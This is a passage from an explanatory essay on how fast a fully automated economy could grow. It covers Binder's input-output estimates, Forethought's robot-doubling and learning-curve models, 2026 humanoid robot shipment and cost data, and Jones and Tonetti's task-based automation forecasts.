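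Copper is the most worrying of the common metals. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock means mining about as much again. The average ore contained 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Halving the grade doubles the amount of rock that must be processed for each tonne of copper. Binder therefore estimates that copper mining would need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne in an economy twice the present size, and 3.3 times as much in one ten times the size. Below a grade of about 0.1%, copper atoms are dispersed inside other minerals, and extracting them might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium is plentiful and can replace copper in most electrical uses.

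Oil would run out much sooner. People have already extracted about half of the oil recoverable with current technology. Building a second copy of today's capital stock would use half to two thirds of the remaining oil, and there is not enough for an economy five times the present size. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times as large as today's. Coal would last far longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

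The economy would therefore have to electrify. With the technology costs projected for 2030, growth at emergency utilisation would be 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar power and four hours of battery storage, though that much storage would not last the night. In the final results, Binder instead assumes that extraction needs twice as much capital, to account for both poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels. This gives growth of 0.70, which looks too optimistic once oil is scarce.

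The calculation omits land, which has a large effect in Hanson's model. If land has a product share of 5%, each doubling of capital lowers output per unit of capital by about 3%, and ten doublings lower it by 29%. With Hanson's fixed share of 23%, just over four doublings cut it in half. The economy could therefore stay close to the self-reproduction rate for many doublings only if land's share is small.

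### Waiting for factories

In the basic calculation, new capital starts producing at once. In reality, steel and concrete may sit in an unfinished factory for months. Suppose capital yields new capital at a rate $r$, but it takes a time $\tau$ before the new capital can be used:

$$\dot K(t) = r\,K(t-\tau)$$

If capital grows steadily at a rate $g$, the stock a time $\tau$ ago was smaller by a factor of $e^{-g\tau}$, so

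$$g = r\,e^{-g\tau}$$

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation because a given delay slows growth more when the economy is growing faster. With $r = 0.8$ and a delay of half a year, the solution is 0.59, since $0.8 \times e^{-0.59 \times 0.5}$ is about 0.59. The delay lengthens the doubling time from 10 months to 14.

Delays also reduce the benefit of better production methods. If $r$ doubles to 1.6, growth rises from 0.59 to 0.98 with a half-year delay, and from 0.38 to 0.54 with a two-year delay.

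Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Materials arrive throughout construction, so on average they wait about half that time. Binder assumes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. These delays reduce growth at emergency utilisation from 0.70 to 0.59, so the economy doubles in 1.2 years. With plants running around the clock, growth falls from 1.20 to 0.95, and the economy doubles in nine months. Buildings and equipment have about equal weight in the growing economy, so the average wait is 3.5 months. With this wait and $r = 0.70$, the simple equation gives 0.59, like the full model.

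### Consumption, and who would buy the output

All these rates assume that nobody consumes anything beyond what production itself requires. To allow for consumption, Binder uses a standard model of saving, named after the economist Frank Ramsey:

$$g = \frac{r - \rho}{\eta}$$

In this formula, $r$ is the growth rate with full reinvestment, $\rho$ is the rate at which people discount the future, and $\eta$ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. The published results fit $\rho = 10\%$ and $\eta = 1.5$. With these values, growth falls to 0.32 at emergency utilisation and 0.57 at round-the-clock utilisation, and people save a little over half of net output.

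The table shows the growth rate per year as Binder adds each step:

| | Present hours | Emergency utilisation | Around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With robot and computing costs | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With costlier extraction | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With construction delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| With consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Final doubling time | 3.0 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

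Accounting for consumption lowers the growth estimate more than any other step, and nobody knows how much people would save in such an economy. Growth at emergency utilisation would be 0.57 with the more patient preferences of Hanson's example ($\rho = 2\%$, $\eta = 1$), and about 0.25 with $\rho = 10\%$ and $\eta = 2$.

Growth also depends on the energy source. With solar power and batteries, the same delays lower growth from 0.45 to 0.40 per year, and consumption lowers it further to 0.20, a doubling time of 3.5 years. That is very fast by historical standards but below the usual 30% threshold for explosive growth.

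Saving matters more here than in Solow's model or Hanson's, because capital is the only source of growth. Other models of automation can be just as sensitive to saving. According to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026), a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde produces either the higher or the lower rate depending only on how saving responds.

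On the fastest path, most output is machinery and buildings for further production, so at first the buyers are other producers. Their demand can sustain growth for some time, despite the common objection that production cannot double every year or two unless somebody wants to buy the output. But investors need a reason to expect that the output will eventually be useful. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At one doubling every 2.2 years, output would take about seven years to grow tenfold.

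Binder also expects competition to keep reinvestment high. If two equally large countries could each grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvested everything and the other only half, the first would have twice the other's output in less than two years. Such competition could sustain growth well after people had as many goods as they wanted. Without it, the owners of the machines might choose to slow down.

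Binder's figures refer to physical output, and GDP could grow much more slowly. Suppose machine-made goods account for 30% of GDP and grow at 0.59 a year, while services that only people can provide grow at 2%. GDP then grows at about 19%. If the goods become so cheap that their share falls to 5%, GDP grows at about 5%, even though the quantity of goods still doubles every 14 months. The share can fall that far only if people spend nearly all their income on human services. It can't in an economy that invests half its income, because new machines also count towards GDP.

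### From today's economy to the fastest path

The self-reproduction rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. To estimate how long the change takes, suppose that investors put a constant fraction $i$ of today's output $Y$ into fully automated production, which reinvests everything it makes:

$$\dot K = gK + iY, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad K = \frac{iY}{g}\left(e^{gt}-1\right)$$

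The table uses a growth rate of 0.59 and assumes that automated production needs capital worth three years of its output.

| Share of today's output invested | Years until automated output equals today's economy | Years until it is ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| 1% | 8.8 | 12.7 |
| 0.1% | 12.7 | 16.6 |

About 13% of US GDP now goes into buildings, housing and equipment, so the first row is close to an upper limit. Investing one-thirteenth as much delays the change by only about four years, because the automated sector soon produces most of its own capital.

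Binder also modeled the transition in more detail, with 71 sectors and consumption kept at or above today's level. Machinery and metals can double within months, because the fastest path needs far more of them than the economy now makes. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important sectors, since they are already large and need a lot of capital. At present hours, their first three doublings take 4.3, 1.9 and 1.5 years. At emergency utilisation, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, but a half-year construction delay and a saving rate of 50% bring it back to 4.3. Dismantling existing buildings and machines for reuse would save a few months at most, because most of them are still in use or, like housing, of little use to industry.

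In the first years, investors would compete with everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Binder therefore expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, and thinks more people may work in factories.

Some tasks may be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still have to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen can do it, so production can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. This is an upper limit, since not everyone can learn the remaining tasks. A twentyfold expansion would take almost ten years at one doubling every 2.2 years, which leaves some time to automate the rest.

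Many economists expect much slower growth in the near future. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4–5% a more reasonable baseline, although they expect AI capabilities to keep improving explosively. Their view conflicts with Binder's less than it seems to, because Binder starts counting only when machines can do all the work needed for industrial production, and the first doubling of electricity takes about four years after that. Moll and Imas also forecast GDP, not physical output.

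The input-output tables do not show when full automation will arrive or whether governments will allow it. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the analysis shows that explosive growth is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. That seems right, although even the possibility was in dispute. When asked about likelihood, Binder replies that the profits would be enormous and that any country could take the lead if others held back. This is a political argument, which the production data can neither support nor refute.

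### Methods chosen for cheap labour

Firms chose their present methods when labour was expensive and interest rates were low. In an automated economy, robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage, and interest rates would be far higher. Binder therefore considers 2017 methods a poor fit, and estimates that methods already known would raise the self-reproduction rate to between 1 and 2 a year. Output would then double in 4 to 8 months ignoring consumption, or in roughly 7 to 14 months with the same saving behaviour as before.

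The most certain part of this increase comes from leaving out whatever exists only for human workers, such as offices and payroll services. If construction is as fast as in the best current projects and regulation causes no delays, leaving these out raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88.

Using cheaper, less durable equipment also speeds up growth. Suppose a building costs 100 and lasts 30 years, and a flimsier one costs 60 and lasts 10. At an interest rate of 5%, the durable building costs 6.4 a year and the flimsy one 7.6. At 70%, the durable one costs 70 a year and the flimsy one 42. In an economy that doubles every year, it matters little whether a building lasts 30 years, because by then it is a negligible part of the economy's capital.

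Better management and a shift back towards methods that use more labour and less machinery bring the rate to about 1.3, but these gains are much less certain. Some of Binder's estimates of how much designers could cut the cost of each kind of equipment come from the AI model Claude and are not based on measurements. Estimates of how easily firms can replace machinery with labour are based on small changes in wages, and may not hold when labour becomes more than ten times cheaper.

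As a separate check, Binder calculated the free-labour rate from US tables going back to 1947 and found that it has more than halved since then. Industry replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also increased the capital needed for each unit of output. A steel mill that needs fifty workers and little machinery is a bad investment when wages are high but a good one when robots are cheap. If the automated economy could choose among methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for 97 comparable products, and some of the other changes were also made, the rate could reach 1.7 to 1.8. The comparison is most reliable for goods that have hardly changed, such as electricity and aluminium. Using only such goods and leaving out what human workers need gives a rate of 1.12.

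The decline since 1947 also affects how to interpret the evidence on learning by doing. Some measured technical progress has saved labour, which would add little to growth once labour is nearly free. For example, the wartime fall in hours of work per aircraft or ship would benefit a robot economy much less than an equal fall in the machinery needed to build them.

### How fast the energy supply could grow

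In the fourth part of the series, "Cheap power", *The AI Industrial Explosion* drops the restriction to known production methods and considers how long each sector would take to produce enough output to replace its own capital. If a sector needs $T$ years, the economy cannot grow faster than $1/T$. With current technology and without construction delays, the whole economy could grow at 1.15 a year once it left out what only human workers need. If it ran on electricity from present-day solar panels, the electricity sector would need 1.6 years to replace itself, and growth would fall to 0.48 a year. Most of the gain from better methods would therefore be lost unless the economy kept burning fossil fuels or found a faster way to build solar power.

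Binder proposes making solar panels as light as possible. Today's panels contain a lot of material to protect them for 25 years. A thin plastic film designed to last one year could, in about ten days, produce the energy needed to make the film, its storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines. With factories and construction delays included, the energy supply could double in about 16 days. The design depends on stacked perovskite solar cells, which manufacturers do not yet make on a large scale, and on abundant robot labour.

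A faster energy supply would not by itself let the whole economy double in weeks. Even if energy were free, growth with present methods would rise only from 1.15 to 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit it. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up with the faster energy supply, but leaves open whether robots, vehicles and chips could, since they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing.

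## Robots that become cheaper as more of them are built

Binder's growth rates stay constant because production methods don't change. If robots and factories get cheaper as the economy makes more of them, each doubling takes less time than the one before. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate how fast self-reproducing robots could multiply at first and how quickly that pace could rise. "Self-reproducing" here describes a whole network of automated factories, not a single robot that copies itself.

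Before such factories exist, Davidson and Hadshar expect AI systems to direct human workers. They guess that this could make each worker twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers could double as office jobs disappear. They estimate the combined gain in physical output at about tenfold, which assumes that output rises in proportion to labour. With the usual labour share of two thirds and no additional machines, the same figures give a seven- to eightfold gain. Either way, the gain happens only once, and further growth depends on robots.

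### An initial doubling time of about a year

One of the note's two estimates compares what factories produce in a year with what they are worth. In 2022, US manufacturers produced 2.6 trillion dollars of value with 5.4 trillion dollars of physical capital. (The note gives both figures in billions, which must be a slip, because its example is a single factory worth a billion dollars. The ratio is the same.) If all this output consisted of new factories and machines, it would match the existing capital after 2.1 years. This assumes the new factories stay idle until the doubling is complete. If they start work at once, capital grows at 48% a year (2.6/5.4) and doubles in 1.4 years.

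Forethought gives two reasons this could be too fast. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and about half the cost of producing capital now goes to human labour, which robots would have to replace at some expense. But automated factories could run day and night, and better management by AI might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. The resulting estimate is a doubling time of a year or less. The management gain is the least certain part of this estimate because it is inferred from differences between average and top firms today, some of which may come from better equipment or easier markets.

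Manufacturers also depend on mines, power stations and builders, whose capital has to grow too. Binder's tables include these industries and give a similar rate, 0.61 a year, with free labour and present working hours.

The other estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back what it cost to make. A US manual worker earns about 40,000 dollars a year. A robot that works three times as many hours, and does twice as much in each, would earn 240,000. If it costs 100,000 dollars to make, it pays for itself in five months.

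But the price of a robot today covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the factory will go on making robots for years. If the robot population is to double every year, new factories have to pay for themselves much sooner. Suppose that factory costs account for a fraction $k$ of the robot's price, and that firms now spread them over ten years. For a doubling time of $T$ years, a robot's earnings cover its full cost when

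$$240\,T = 100\left[(1-k) + \frac{10\,k}{T}\right]$$

The solution is 1.1 years if factories account for a fifth of the price, 1.6 years if they account for half, and 2.0 years if they account for all of it. Forethought settles on one to two years, partly because building factories in weeks would be extremely expensive. It then shortens this to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's cost.

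A more serious problem is that the robot earns today's wages, which reflect a shortage of workers. Once robots are plentiful, each extra one adds much less, and by Hanson's rule its earnings fall towards the cost of providing it. In Binder's central case a robot earns back its cost in six weeks, yet the economy still takes about a year to double, because everything else has to double too. The payback time is a good measure of how profitable the first robots would be, but not of how fast an economy could grow. Forethought also puts less weight on it.

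The note's main text puts initial doublings at around a year, but its appendix concludes that they would probably take "a few years". Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in number about every two years, so an initial doubling time of one year is possible but on the fast side. The world's stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025 to 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At that rate it doubles every eight years.

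### How learning speeds up each doubling

Suppose the cost of new robots, and of the factories that make them, halves after $n$ doublings of the stock $K$. Cost is then proportional to $K^{-b}$, with $b = 1/n$. If each robot still produces as much as before, the same effort now builds twice as many new ones, so halving the cost doubles the growth rate:

$$\dot K = g_0\left(\frac{K}{K_0}\right)^{b} K$$

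Here $g_0$ is the initial growth rate and $K_0$ the initial stock. Dividing both sides by $K^{1+b}$ and integrating gives

$$\frac{K}{K_0} = \left(1 - b\,g_0\,t\right)^{-1/b}$$

The bracket shrinks to zero after $1/(b g_0)$ years, and at that moment the formula gives an infinite number of robots. With an initial doubling time of one year, $g_0$ is 0.693 and the date is $1.44\,n$ years away:

| Doublings needed to halve the cost ($n$) | Fall in cost per doubling | First doubling | Thousandfold growth | Infinite stock |
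|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 8.7 months | 1.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 3 | 21% | 10.7 months | 3.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 5 | 13% | 11.2 months | 5.4 years | 7.2 years |
| No learning | 0% | 12 months | 10 years | Never |

If the first doubling takes two years instead of one, all the times double.

There cannot be infinitely many robots, so at least one assumption must fail before the date in the last column. Costs may stop falling, construction may not keep up, or energy may run out. The formula therefore cannot predict when growth ends. The thousandfold column is more informative because it requires learning to continue for only ten doublings.

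Forethought expects $n$ to lie between one and five. For lack of reliable data on robots, this range comes from other products:

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots (ARK Invest, an investment firm) | 1 |

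Several of these ranges extend to ten doublings, in which case the stock of robots would become infinite in 14 years. The industry figures come from Nagy and colleagues' data and are based on the assumption that experience caused the whole decline in cost. Studies that allow for other progress over time find that experience reduces cost by less. Batteries would need about seven doublings and wartime contract prices about nine, so the stock would become infinite in 10 or 13 years, respectively.

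The figure for the whole economy comes from a study of research spending and does not measure production experience. It matches the US estimate of about 0.32 for $\lambda/\beta$, since 1/0.32 is roughly three. Using it for robots requires the extra assumption that total research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does, which is plausible if robots or AI systems do the research.

### Robot production and prices in 2026

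Humanoid robots now sell in large enough numbers for a first rough check of how fast their price falls as more are built. According to the market research firm IDC, manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, and the average price fell from about 37,000 dollars to just under 30,000 (summarised in Koetsier (2026), *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). IDC also counted about 18,000 shipments in 2025, six times the 2024 figure (CGTN (2026), *IDC report*). Total shipments since the start of 2024 therefore grew about sixfold in the year to mid-2026, or 2.6 doublings. The price fell 20% over that period, or about 8% per doubling. At that rate, halving the price would take eight or more doublings.

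Prices can also mislead, because they include profits. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, published detailed accounts when it went public in 2026. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* gives its early sales, and China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) the three-year total of 5,632. Revenue figures from 张 (2026), in *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至*, and profit margins from 郑 (2026), in *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*, then make it possible to work out what each robot cost to produce:

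| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price (yuan) | Production cost (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 593,000 | 73,000 |
| 2024 | 410 | 261,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025 | About 5,200 | 166,000 | 61,000 |

The price fell by 72% in two years, but the production cost fell by only 16%. Most of the price decline came from a lower profit margin. Between 2024 and 2025, cost fell by 24% while the total number sold rose nearly fourteenfold, a decline of about 7% per doubling of total sales. This figure may overstate the learning, because sales were shifting from a full-size model to smaller ones, or understate it, because a newer robot can do more for the same money. Two years of data from one company are not conclusive, but they don't support ARK Invest's figure of 50% per doubling.

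A production cost of 61,000 yuan is about 9,000 dollars, far below the 100,000 dollars that Forethought assumed. The cheapest new models sell for even less. Models from the Chinese company PrimeBOT start at 19,999 yuan, or about 3,000 dollars, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*.

But these machines cannot yet do a manual worker's job. MERICS, a research institute that studies China, cites an assessment that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people, whereas the payback estimate assumes that they are twice as efficient as an average worker. At half efficiency, but working three times the hours, a robot would do work worth 60,000 dollars a year. If it cost 30,000 dollars, it would pay for itself in six months, about the same as in the original estimate, because the lower price roughly offsets the lower productivity.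 Counterpoint Research (2026) found that only 13% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. Most of the rest went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data.

Counts of humanoid robot shipments vary widely, probably because firms define humanoids differently. For the first half of 2026, TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports about 19,100 worldwide, while 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports a Chinese industry body's figure of more than 40,000 from China alone. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) gives Counterpoint's total for the first nine months as over 38,000.

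Bank of America expects annual humanoid robot shipments to grow from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030 (The Business Times, *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*, 2026), doubling about every 13 months. This is close to the one-year doubling in the model, but the cause is different. People and existing factories build these robots with money from outside the industry, and a small industry can double quickly by drawing on a large economy. For example, PrimeBOT's total output doubled from 5,000 to 10,000 in two weeks.

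### The rest of the capital stock

Robots are only a small part of what an automated economy has to reproduce. In Binder's calculation, growth would rise by less than a tenth even if robots and computing were free. The experience curves for buildings, machine tools, metals and power supply matter most.

Forethought acknowledges that capital goods with a less favourable experience curve could hold back growth. In a simple extension of the model, the economy needs robots and other capital in fixed proportions, and each initially makes up half the cost of expansion. If robots keep getting cheaper but the other capital never does, the growth rate can at most double, so the doubling time never falls below six months. If the other capital initially makes up only a tenth of the cost, the growth rate can rise up to tenfold, to a doubling every five weeks.

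The result depends greatly on whether the slower half improves slowly or not at all. If robots halve in cost with every doubling and other capital with every five doublings, the formula reaches infinity after 4.3 years, the same as if everything had an $n$ of three. But some important costs, such as the installation and permit costs of wind farms, may hardly fall.

Land and other fixed inputs slow the process too. If their share of output is $f$, the growth rate is proportional to $K^{b-f}$ instead of $K^{b}$. With $n = 3$ and a fixed share of 5%, the stock becomes infinite after 5.1 years instead of 4.3. With Hanson's share of 23%, it takes 14 years if $n = 3$, and if $n = 5$ growth slows down instead of accelerating.

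The equation also measures experience by the present stock, although people learn from everything they have ever produced. This hardly matters for humanoids, because nearly all of them are new. But most of the machine tools and buildings ever made are probably no longer in use. If the present stock is a third of everything ever produced, doubling it adds only a third to total experience. With $n = 3$, the stock then becomes infinite after 5.6 years instead of 4.3.

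Construction time has a larger effect because it eliminates the infinity. If new capital takes half a year to build, whatever comes into use today must come from the finite amount of capital that existed half a year ago. Growth can still accelerate, but by a much smaller factor than costs fall. By the delay equation, a half-year wait lengthens the initial doubling time from 12 months to 16. If costs then fell to a hundredth, the economy would double every seven weeks, instead of every four days without the delay. Faster growth than that would require shorter construction times.

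If learning reached a limit, growth would stop accelerating but would remain fast. For example, if learning stopped after ten doublings with $n = 3$, the growth rate would stay at ten times its initial level.

### Biological and energy limits

Forethought uses living things to estimate how fast machines could ultimately reproduce. Some bacteria double within hours, but they are too simple to be a good model for machines that must build a whole economy. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days under ideal conditions, and rats can double in about six weeks. Forethought therefore treats days to weeks as a plausible lower limit on the doubling time of machines.

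These examples show that complicated objects can copy themselves quickly, but flies and rats start with food that other organisms have made, while an industrial economy has to start with ore and sunlight. The examples also don't show that anyone could design machines that reproduce like animals and still take instructions. If rats are the right comparison, the formula soon reaches their doubling time of six weeks. Starting from a doubling time of one year, it does so after 88% of the time it takes the stock to become infinite, whatever the value of $n$. For $n = 3$, that is after 3.8 years.

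Energy limits the number of robots. Sunlight reaches the Earth at a rate of about $2 \times 10^{17}$ watts, and a human body uses about 100 watts. If 5% of the sunlight powered robots as efficient as the human body, it could support $10^{14}$ of them, more than 10,000 for every person alive. By 2025, people had built fewer than 100,000 humanoids, so their number could grow by a factor of a billion, or 30 doublings. After those 30 doublings, the doubling time would fall to about six days with $n = 5$, or about nine hours with $n = 3$. Forethought concludes that robots could reach the biological speed limit long before they ran out of energy.

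The calculation is misleading because it starts from the tiny number of humanoids, while the growth rate depends on the whole capital stock. Humanity already uses about one five-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. Using 5% would be a 250-fold increase, which is only eight doublings if energy use rises in proportion to capital. Far less learning would then take place before the economy reached the limit. The table includes the weaker learning found in wartime contract prices ($n = 9$) and ignores construction delays and land:

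| Doublings needed to halve the cost ($n$) | Doubling time at the energy limit | Years to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 days | 1.4 |
| 3 | 8 weeks | 3.6 |
| 5 | 4 months | 4.8 |
| 9 | 6.5 months | 6.0 |
| No learning | 12 months | 8.0 |

The economy would get to doubling every few days before it reached the energy limit only if learning were very strong. Better energy efficiency would leave more room for growth, but each halving of energy use per unit of capital would allow just one more doubling of the capital stock.

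## Forecasts from models in which automation and research advance gradually

Binder's and Forethought's growth rates apply to an economy in which machines can already do all the work. Before that, people still do some tasks, and growth depends on how much those tasks hold back the rest of the economy. Models of this period differ widely on how soon growth speeds up. In one, income per person is only about 13% above its old trend by 2060. In another, growth becomes infinite within six years once AI does all software research and a little of the research in other fields.

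### Why the last human tasks matter so much

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out the problem in a 2019 model of AI as automation. Production requires many tasks, and having plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another. The CES function expresses this if its inputs are tasks instead of capital and labour:

$$Y = \left[\int_0^1 y_i^{\,\rho}\, di\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\varepsilon-1}{\varepsilon}$$

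Here $y_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that gets done, and $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When $\varepsilon$ is below one, the scarcest tasks limit output. Economists call these tasks bottlenecks or weak links.

Suppose people do every task in equal amounts and output is 1. Machines then take over 90% of the tasks and do a thousand times as much of each:

| Elasticity between tasks | Output if the displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
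|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 9.9 | 92 |
| 1 (as in Hanson's model) | 501 | 631 |

In the first two rows, even infinitely productive machines would add almost nothing more to output. But if the displaced workers can do the remaining tasks, ten times as many people work on the last tenth of tasks, and output is about ten times as high as if they stayed idle.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this reasoning to the present economy. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share $s$ of GDP, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

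$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)}$$

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by just 0.9%. If cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP, automating all of it with infinite productivity would add 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports the same 19% from a later article by Charles Jones, in which cognitive work makes up half of all inputs. The formula gives 19% for that share when the elasticity is 0.2.

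These figures are low partly because they assume that "nothing else changes", so the displaced workers stay idle. If those workers all moved into physical work and were as good at it as the people already there, the amount of physical work would double and the 19% gain would become 48%. That is still small compared with infinite productivity in a third of the economy.

### What automation has contributed so far

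Jones and Tonetti use the same framework to measure how much of past US growth came from automation. As in Hanson's second model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, but the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3 instead of 1.

At the moment a firm switches a task from a person to a machine, the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving faster than the person would have. This gives a simple equation for total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain:

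$$g_{\text{TFP}} = g_{\text{base}} + s_K\,(g_{\text{machines}} - g_{\text{people}})$$

The base rate includes people's improvement at given tasks and any other progress. The last term is the extra improvement of machines, multiplied by capital's share of income, $s_K$, because it applies only to tasks that machines do.

To use the equation, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks had been automated. They asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. In US private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

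On these estimates, machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's, and 9.5 points faster in the computer industry. People's productivity growth in private business was about zero. This is plausible because gains from education are counted separately, and a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at a task such as inverting a matrix than a graduate was in 1950.

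Jones and Tonetti then calculated that if machines had improved just as fast after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks, productivity growth would have been at least 87% lower. Better machines would have made the already automated tasks so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42%. Further improvements to those machines would then have added little to growth. In the computer industry, freezing automation in 1987 would have reduced productivity growth by only 20%, because even the base rate of progress there was fast.

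The estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true rate of automation was half the estimated rate, the measured gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. An elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3 lowers the loss from freezing automation to 57%, and an elasticity of 0.5 raises it to 134%, which means productivity would have fallen. In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the weak link in their results.

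The low elasticity has better support. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and in this model the elasticity between tasks must be even lower, because firms can also respond to high wages by automating. The falling share of US business income that goes to computers is further evidence. It fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power became vastly more plentiful. If the elasticity were above one, the share would have grown as computers became cheaper.

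But better computers lower the computer share, while new tasks for computers raise it, as they seem to have done in the late 1990s. The decline shows that the first effect was stronger for two decades, when computers were mostly tools for human workers. It is weaker evidence about a period in which computers take over many new tasks at once.

### A slow acceleration

For their forecast, Jones and Tonetti add the research equation introduced earlier, $\dot A/A = \delta R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$. In their version, $A$ is the stock of ideas, $\lambda$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 3. Research effort $R$ is a constant fraction of output. More ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people, so firms automate more tasks. Automation raises output, which pays for more research. (Neither this model nor the one discussed below includes learning by doing, so all progress comes from research.)

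The long-run outcome depends on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and historical data contain little information about them. Jones and Tonetti therefore simulate three cases. If machines eventually become able to do every task, growth explodes. If 3% of tasks always require people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. In the intermediate case, the share of tasks that require people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

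The three paths look almost the same for the next 75 years. The January version puts income per person 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. The March version lowers these figures to 3% and 13%, with growth rising from 2.0% a year to only about 2.5% over the next half-century. The slides Jones presented in May for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) have slightly higher numbers, with income about 15% above trend instead of 13%.

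The second set of simulations assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% a year and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. In the May slides, growth in this case reaches 13%. The simulation starts in 2020, but US income per person has grown far less than 4% a year since then, so the result is better read as an explosion about 40 years after machines everywhere begin to improve that fast.

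In the intermediate case, the long-run growth of income per person follows a formula much like Hanson's formula with learning:

$$g = \frac{\Phi\, n}{1-\Phi}$$

Here $n$ is population growth and $\Phi$ is the feedback, the percentage by which a 1% rise in output eventually raises output again through research, automation and investment. For private business, $\Phi$ is 0.95, so with population growth of 1% a year, income per person would eventually grow at 19% a year, though reaching that rate would take centuries. In the computer-industry case, $\Phi$ is 2.06, so growth accelerates without limit.

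The 0.95 is so close to one that small changes reverse the long-run outcome. It is based on capital's share of income settling at 36%, and a share of just under 38% would push the feedback above one. (The paper's parameters as listed give 41%, but exchanging two of them, 3.46 and 3.93, gives 36%, so the paper seems to have swapped them.) As with Hanson's labour shares of 0.241 and 0.24, the difference between capital shares of 36% and 38% would hardly show this century.

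### When automated research is enough

Jones and Tonetti base their choice of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ on a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues of whether ideas are getting harder to find. The study found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, the study's results imply the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ of about 0.32 used earlier, so a 10% increase in research effort eventually improves technology by only about 3%.

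Trammell and Korinek give a condition for automated research to cause explosive growth despite this. In the notation used here, it takes two steps to derive. Suppose machines do all research, and research spending is a constant share of output. In the long run, technology then grows at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of output. Output in turn grows at $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the growth rate of technology, as in Solow's model. Each round of feedback is therefore larger than the one before if

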